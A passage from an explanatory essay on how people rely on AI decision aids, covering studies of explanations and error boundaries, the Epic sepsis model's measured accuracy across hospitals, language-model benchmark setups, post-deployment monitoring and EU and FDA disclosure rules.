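This experiment can't show how much the confidence scores helped, because no group saw recommendations without them. A score helps only if it reflects the real chance of error. The model's original scores for reviews didn't reflect it, so the researchers corrected them with labelled examples. Such a correction may fail in new conditions, as D'Amour's results with a new camera suggest.

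### When explanations reduced overreliance

Explanations helped people catch the model's mistakes on book reviews. When the model was wrong, people who saw the evidence for its answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people working alone usually judged correctly. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the explanations stopped persuading people after the model made a few obvious mistakes.

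The researchers also tried showing evidence against the model's answer by having their software highlight both the most positive and the most negative passages when confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on those reviews, as intended. But disagreeing with a doubtful answer helps only if the person can find a better one, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

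*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports a benefit from explanations when people had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed fluid around the lung. They could see the original image, so they could check an explanation against it. Two earlier examples are Mercado's displays, which also showed the software agent's uncertainty, and Adebayo's scores for named concepts. Adebayo's scores led people to reject a faulty model only when a warning came with them.

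In these cases, people could judge the model's answer using something besides the explanation, such as their own knowledge, the original image or a warning. An explanation that only supports the model's answer gives an operator little to check that answer against.

### Learning where a model fails

People can also learn when to distrust a model without knowing anything about how it works. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. They used a game set on an assembly line to study how people learn this boundary. An AI adviser called Marvin says whether each object is defective, and the player either accepts the answer or presses a button to compute the right one.

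Accepting a correct answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and pressing the button earns nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) cents

This is positive only when p is above 0.8. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't solve the task themselves and could only watch where Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player learned to override Marvin on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realized that colour didn't matter. The player made most of their mistakes in about the first 45 rounds. Players generally did better when one such rule described Marvin's errors than when two were needed, and worse when the objects had more features.

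The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered even more. In versions where Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in a certain group and never outside it, the share of players who made the best choice rose over time towards 100%. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of that group and on 15% of everything else. The best policy was still to override Marvin inside the group and accept its answers outside, where accepting earned an average of 1 cent. But the share of players who chose correctly stayed near 50%, apparently because the errors outside the group hid the pattern.

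Two models with the same accuracy can therefore be very different to work with. If a readmission model fails mainly on older patients with high blood pressure, staff may learn to check those patients, but experience won't help much if the errors look random. These results come from only 25 players per condition. They may also overstate how well people learn, because the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless workers. Players found out at once whether they had been right, whereas hospital staff may wait thirty days to find out.

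Developers could shorten this learning by telling operators where the model fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes "behavior descriptions", which state how a model performs on particular groups of cases. Developers get these from testing, and operators can use them without seeing the model's weights or explanations of its outputs.

Such knowledge can go out of date when the model changes, a problem that *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of a ward's patients, all of them on dialysis, and the nurses have learned to check those patients themselves. If the nurses always get them right, no errors remain. An update then halves the model's error rate to 5%, but its mistakes are now about patients with asthma, whom nobody checks, so the ward's error rate rises from zero to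 5%.

### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result was expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread within the groups. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results, and the researchers suggest that the field put less effort into studying them.

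What mattered more was who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI outperformed people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own. One experiment they describe used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
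| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits the example of asthma and pneumonia.

The finding about explanations is an average over very different experiments, so some explanations may help and others may harm. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect whether the effect depends on the type of AI. The analysis is therefore good evidence that adding an explanation does not reliably improve decisions, but weak evidence that every kind of explanation fails to improve them.

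In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reported on 1,955 results for generative AI from 420 papers, which AI agents had found, read and coded. As in their earlier study, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier study, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it did not (p = 0.002).

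This may be because a chatbot's explanation often contains facts that a person can use, whereas a heat map does not. But the comparison is between experiments that also differ in other ways, and the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number. They treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments. A larger gain over people alone also doesn't show that people became better at spotting errors, because if the AI is good, they can gain by agreeing with it more often.

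### What staged experiments leave open

Many of these participants were online workers with no training in the task. The 2026 analysis found that such workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may understate what a trained operator can do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on identifying targets. It suggests that the cadets' training made them more likely to use AI appropriately, while acknowledging that this is unproven.

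The tasks are also short. Participants spent an average of 13 minutes on the review experiments, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study saw only six cases with AI. Someone who uses a model every day for a year may learn its weaknesses or stop checking it, and neither change would be visible in a single session.

A written case also leaves out much of the work. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic design, in which doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit and prescribed treatment while an experimenter played the nurse. The doctors received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force instead of relying on surveys. Its findings suggest that people may not always consider an AI tool's data at all. A survey could easily miss this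 because it puts the recommendation in front of them.

Staged errors also make results harder to interpret. In the chest X-ray study with eye tracking, 18 of the AI's recommendations were correct and 6 were wrong, and each X-ray always came with the same recommendation. If people did worse when the AI was wrong, the reason may be that those X-rays were harder. The error rate in such a study also can't be used to estimate the rate in a clinic, because the researchers chose it.

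That choice can decide whether a model appears to help. In Jabbour's experiment, half the cases with AI had biased predictions, and on average the AI made clinicians less accurate. If s is the share of cases with biased predictions, the estimates for clinicians without explanations give

average change in accuracy = 2.9 × (1 − s) − 11.3 × s percentage points

This is zero when s is about 0.20. With explanations, the same calculation uses 4.4 and 9.1, and the break-even point is about 0.33. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model would help clinicians if fewer than a fifth of its predictions were biased in this way, or fewer than a third if it came with explanations. A hospital would have to measure how often the model is wrong on the hospital's own patients to find out whether it would help there.

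## Performance in use, and what operators are told about it

Hundreds of American hospitals could have made that measurement with the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and about one in three patients who die in hospital have it. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other details in the record. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

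The first version is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It is the same kind of model as the invented readmission formula with four inputs, and its algorithm is just as easy to explain.

### A familiar formula with a poor record

Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers who tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the results were:

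| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 18% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert (sensitivity) | 33% |
| Other stays without an alert (specificity) | 83% |
| Alerts that were right (positive predictive value) | 12% |

The model flagged 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Epic replied that the model might have kept those 183 patients from being missed, that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flags many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reports that Epic also pointed to research at the University of Colorado's hospitals, where the model was more accurate than the warning score already in use. These are fair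 points. Whether 183 patients justify nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much work it takes to check each alert, and a model with a low AUC can still improve on a worse tool.

Epic's customers could see a good deal of the model, though it is often called a black box. Epic said in its statement that hospital administrators had access to the full formula and its inputs, and that a customer website gave accuracy figures and training information. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) adds that clinicians could hover over a score to see which inputs it used, and that the company supplied a tool for testing the model on a hospital's own patients.

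A hospital could therefore know the algorithm, the weights and a performance figure, and still expect far too much of the model. To calculate that figure, Epic's developers had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it measured how well the model predicted the sepsis clinicians had recognized, and clinicians miss some cases.

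A later study of 77,000 patients examined how the model's performance depended on when it gave its scores. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those from before the first order for a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect the doctors' own suspicions (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and antibiotics, these enter the record and raise the score. An alert at that point is likely to be right, but the doctor no longer needs it.

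Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic had fixed the weights, so operators at the best and worst sites would have read the same formula. Some of the range comes from differences in how researchers defined sepsis and which scores they counted, and some from differences between patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

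### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which makes it much harder to read than a list of weights, and each hospital adjusts it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. They chose a threshold at each site that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

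| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The old version had an AUC of between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. The new one did better at all four, although the hospitals could no longer read the model. Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis used in training and added the local adjustment, so the improvement may have little to do with the switch to trees.

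A score of 20 is a warning at Michigan but unremarkable at Emory, so a nurse who moved between the two would have to relearn how to interpret the score. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon or Emory, mainly because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth.

The figures also leave out some patients. The new version is unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If the model detects 60% of the remaining 70%, it detects about 42% of all cases there.

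Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in and around Boston and compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.94 under one based on the government's measure of hospital quality. The patients and scores were the same each time, so a supplier could truthfully report any of the three figures.

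The AUC also depends on the mix of patients. Two-thirds of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. The model easily scores septic patients higher than people with sprained ankles, which raises the AUC. Doctors on a ward see only admitted patients, who are harder to tell apart. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, the AUC under the research definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

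### Why reading exposed the asthma rule

The pneumonia risk model is the best-known case in which researchers read a model and found something that a test had missed. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trace it to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of records, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

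Another method in the project produced written rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, according to the abstract of Caruana's AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors attributed the pattern to the intensive care that such patients often received.

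The team assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma as an input, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received prompt treatment, and the network would have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

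Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to some of the same records with a more flexible kind of readable model. It draws a separate curve for each input and adds up their heights, along with a few terms for pairs of inputs:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

The model's AUC on held-out patients was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best black-box model tested. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within thirty days, it scored 0.783 and the best black-box model scored 0.784. These results are good evidence for Rudin's view that readable models can match opaque ones on data like these.

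The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that early treatment was again the reason. An odd curve for heart rate led them to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had entered zero when the rate was normal or when nobody had measured it.

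Reading the model worked well here because asthma's effect appears in a single term, and doctors knew that it pointed the wrong way for treatment decisions. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the same model good for health insurers, who don't use it to decide who gets care.

The researchers could delete the asthma term or redraw it to raise the risk, but they couldn't learn its correct value by reading the model. Most of the asthma patients in the records had intensive treatment, so the records don't show how many would have died at home. Hospitals can't ethically withhold treatment to find out.

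A doctor who read the first sepsis model's formula might have noticed that antibiotics were among the inputs and asked whether the score rose only after treatment had begun. But the weight on antibiotics would not have looked wrong, since patients taking them are more likely to have sepsis. The problem was the timing, which a list of weights doesn't show. The formula also didn't show the use of billing codes, so a hospital had to read how Epic had trained the model to learn about that. To learn that the AUC was 0.63 instead of 0.76 or more, somebody had to compare the model's scores with patients' outcomes.

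### Test scores depend on the test

Counting has its own difficulties, for example with recent language models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Results* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November 2026 and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%.

The 100% came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%. Someone choosing between the two models would pick a different one depending on which pair of scores they used.

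ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a model on the standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model. ARC Prize answered that only a common setup allows fair comparisons.

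Both are right, but an operator is concerned more narrowly with how the model will perform in its own software. If that software discards the model's reasoning between steps, the lower score is probably the better guide to what its staff will see.

A benchmark may also test different work from what an operator needs done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

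Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest that benchmark scores differ from performance at work because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. A single index number also hides differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 on Epoch's overall index, but 164 to 167 on software engineering.

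More realistic tests don't settle which model is best for everyone. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though the model does badly at software engineering. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. A law firm and a research group could each rely on a careful test of real work and reasonably buy different models.

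### Keeping track of performance after installation

The most direct remedy is to test the model where it will be used. Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis model for more than five months before their hospitals decided whether to adopt it. Clinicians never saw the scores, which the researchers later compared with the patients' outcomes. They also calculated the AUC for each week and found no decline.

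Once staff see a model's scores, their response can distort the measure of its accuracy, which can't happen in a silent test. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A doctor who sees an alert may order both, and the alert then counts as correct partly because it went off. The effect was probably small in their study, since sepsis rates didn't change when the new version replaced the old one. A readmission model can instead look less accurate than it is. If nurses telephone the flagged patients and keep some of them out of hospital, those successes count as false alarms. A developer who retrained the model on such records could make it score these patients as low risk, much as intensive care had made asthma look safe.

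Outcomes also arrive late, after thirty days for a readmission and often after months for a loan default. Small numbers add to the delay. Suppose a hospital flags 150 patients a month and 40% of them return. The standard error of that percentage is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 150) = 0.04

so the monthly figure will often be anywhere from 32% to 48% by chance alone. If the true share fell to 35%, the hospital would need several months of results to be confident of it.

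Many engineers monitor the inputs instead, because they can see them immediately. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, warn that changes in the inputs are only weakly related to losses in performance. A fault that wipes out a whole group of inputs may do much less harm than a short delay in updating one important input.

Researchers have therefore tried to estimate current performance from old outcomes and new inputs. The usual method is reweighting. Suppose a readmission model is wrong about 10% of patients under 70 and 20% of older patients, and its test set had equal numbers of each, for an overall error rate of 15%. At a new hospital, 80% of patients are over 70. The estimate becomes

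0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%

This is correct if the model is as accurate within each age group as it was before. But suppose older patients at the new hospital have nobody to look after them at home, and the model is wrong about 30% of them. The true error rate would then be 26%, and an operator could not tell this from the new inputs.

Leest and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails, with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, users really did listen less. In another, a software fault set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, although they were listening as before. The researchers compared reweighting with optimal transport, a method that matches each new case to an old one and borrows its outcome. That makes sense if the records have changed and the people haven't. The table gives the average error in the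 estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Fault in the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption held. When the assumption failed, the estimate was less accurate than the old score, and an operator can't tell from the inputs alone whether the assumption holds. Leest and colleagues propose recreating known software faults in old data with known outcomes, then reweighting that data by the inputs the faults didn't affect. This generally gave better estimates in experiments with simulated faults. It requires that engineers have found the faults and that the unaffected inputs still relate to the outcomes as they did before.

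Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, reweight old cases until the spread of each input, and of the model's own predictions, matches the new data. They report estimates of the new error 30% to 70% better than those of earlier methods. Their analysis starts from a standard limit on how far such an estimate can be from the truth:

|true error − estimated error| ≤ D + λ

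D is the remaining difference between the reweighted inputs and the new ones, measured by how much it could affect comparisons between models in the class. λ is the lowest total error that any single model in the class could achieve on the two populations together. If the same inputs lead to different outcomes in the two populations, no single model does well on both, and λ is large. Amoukou and colleagues say no reweighting method can be expected to work in that case.

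A hospital can reduce D using inputs alone, but it needs outcomes from its own patients to know λ. An estimate made without labels is still useful while the hospital waits for those outcomes, especially if it follows up a small random sample of patients to check the estimate.

### What suppliers must tell operators

Some laws require people to explain a decision, and others require them to report how well a system performs. For example, an American lender who must give a rejected applicant specific reasons can meet that duty without saying how often the model is right.

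Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act covers what the supplier of a high-risk system must tell the organization that uses it. The instructions must state the level of accuracy that users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for the groups of people on whom the organization will use the system. The supplier must describe features that help explain the outputs, but only "where applicable". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and requires the supplier to declare that level in the instructions, but it sets no minimum figure.

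A separate provision, Article 86, entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organization that made the decision must give the explanation but doesn't have to include an error rate.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply Articles 13 and 15 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

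Even full compliance with Article 13 might not have warned a hospital about the sepsis model. Epic had given its customers an accuracy figure and a way to find out how it had trained the model. But they lacked an accuracy figure for their own patients, based on a definition of sepsis that mattered to doctors and on scores the model gave before treatment. A supplier can't produce a figure for a hospital's own patients without the hospital's help.

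The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, published guiding principles on transparency with the British and Canadian regulators in 2024. The principles define transparency as how clearly a supplier communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Information about performance is therefore a standard part of the definition, with an account of the logic optional. The principles aren't binding. More detailed draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that labels describe performance, including differences between groups of patients.

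Many tools never go through FDA review. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from the agency's device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. An explanation can therefore help a product avoid a review of its performance. For software that counts as a moderate-risk device, MedCity News noted in 2021, manufacturers generally need to show only that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Several hospitals were then using algorithms to predict the course of Covid-19, and the FDA had cleared none of them.

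Public summaries of FDA-authorized AI medical devices often omit information a hospital would want. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined summaries for 130 devices. Of these, 93 reported no test at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices. Fewer than half of the summaries gave detailed performance results, and only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. Suppliers may have given regulators or customers more than they published, so these figures describe only what is public.

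If a model's documentation doesn't cover the kind of patients a hospital treats, the hospital has to test the model itself. Nong and colleagues (2025) surveyed American hospitals for *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*. About 65% of them used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own data.
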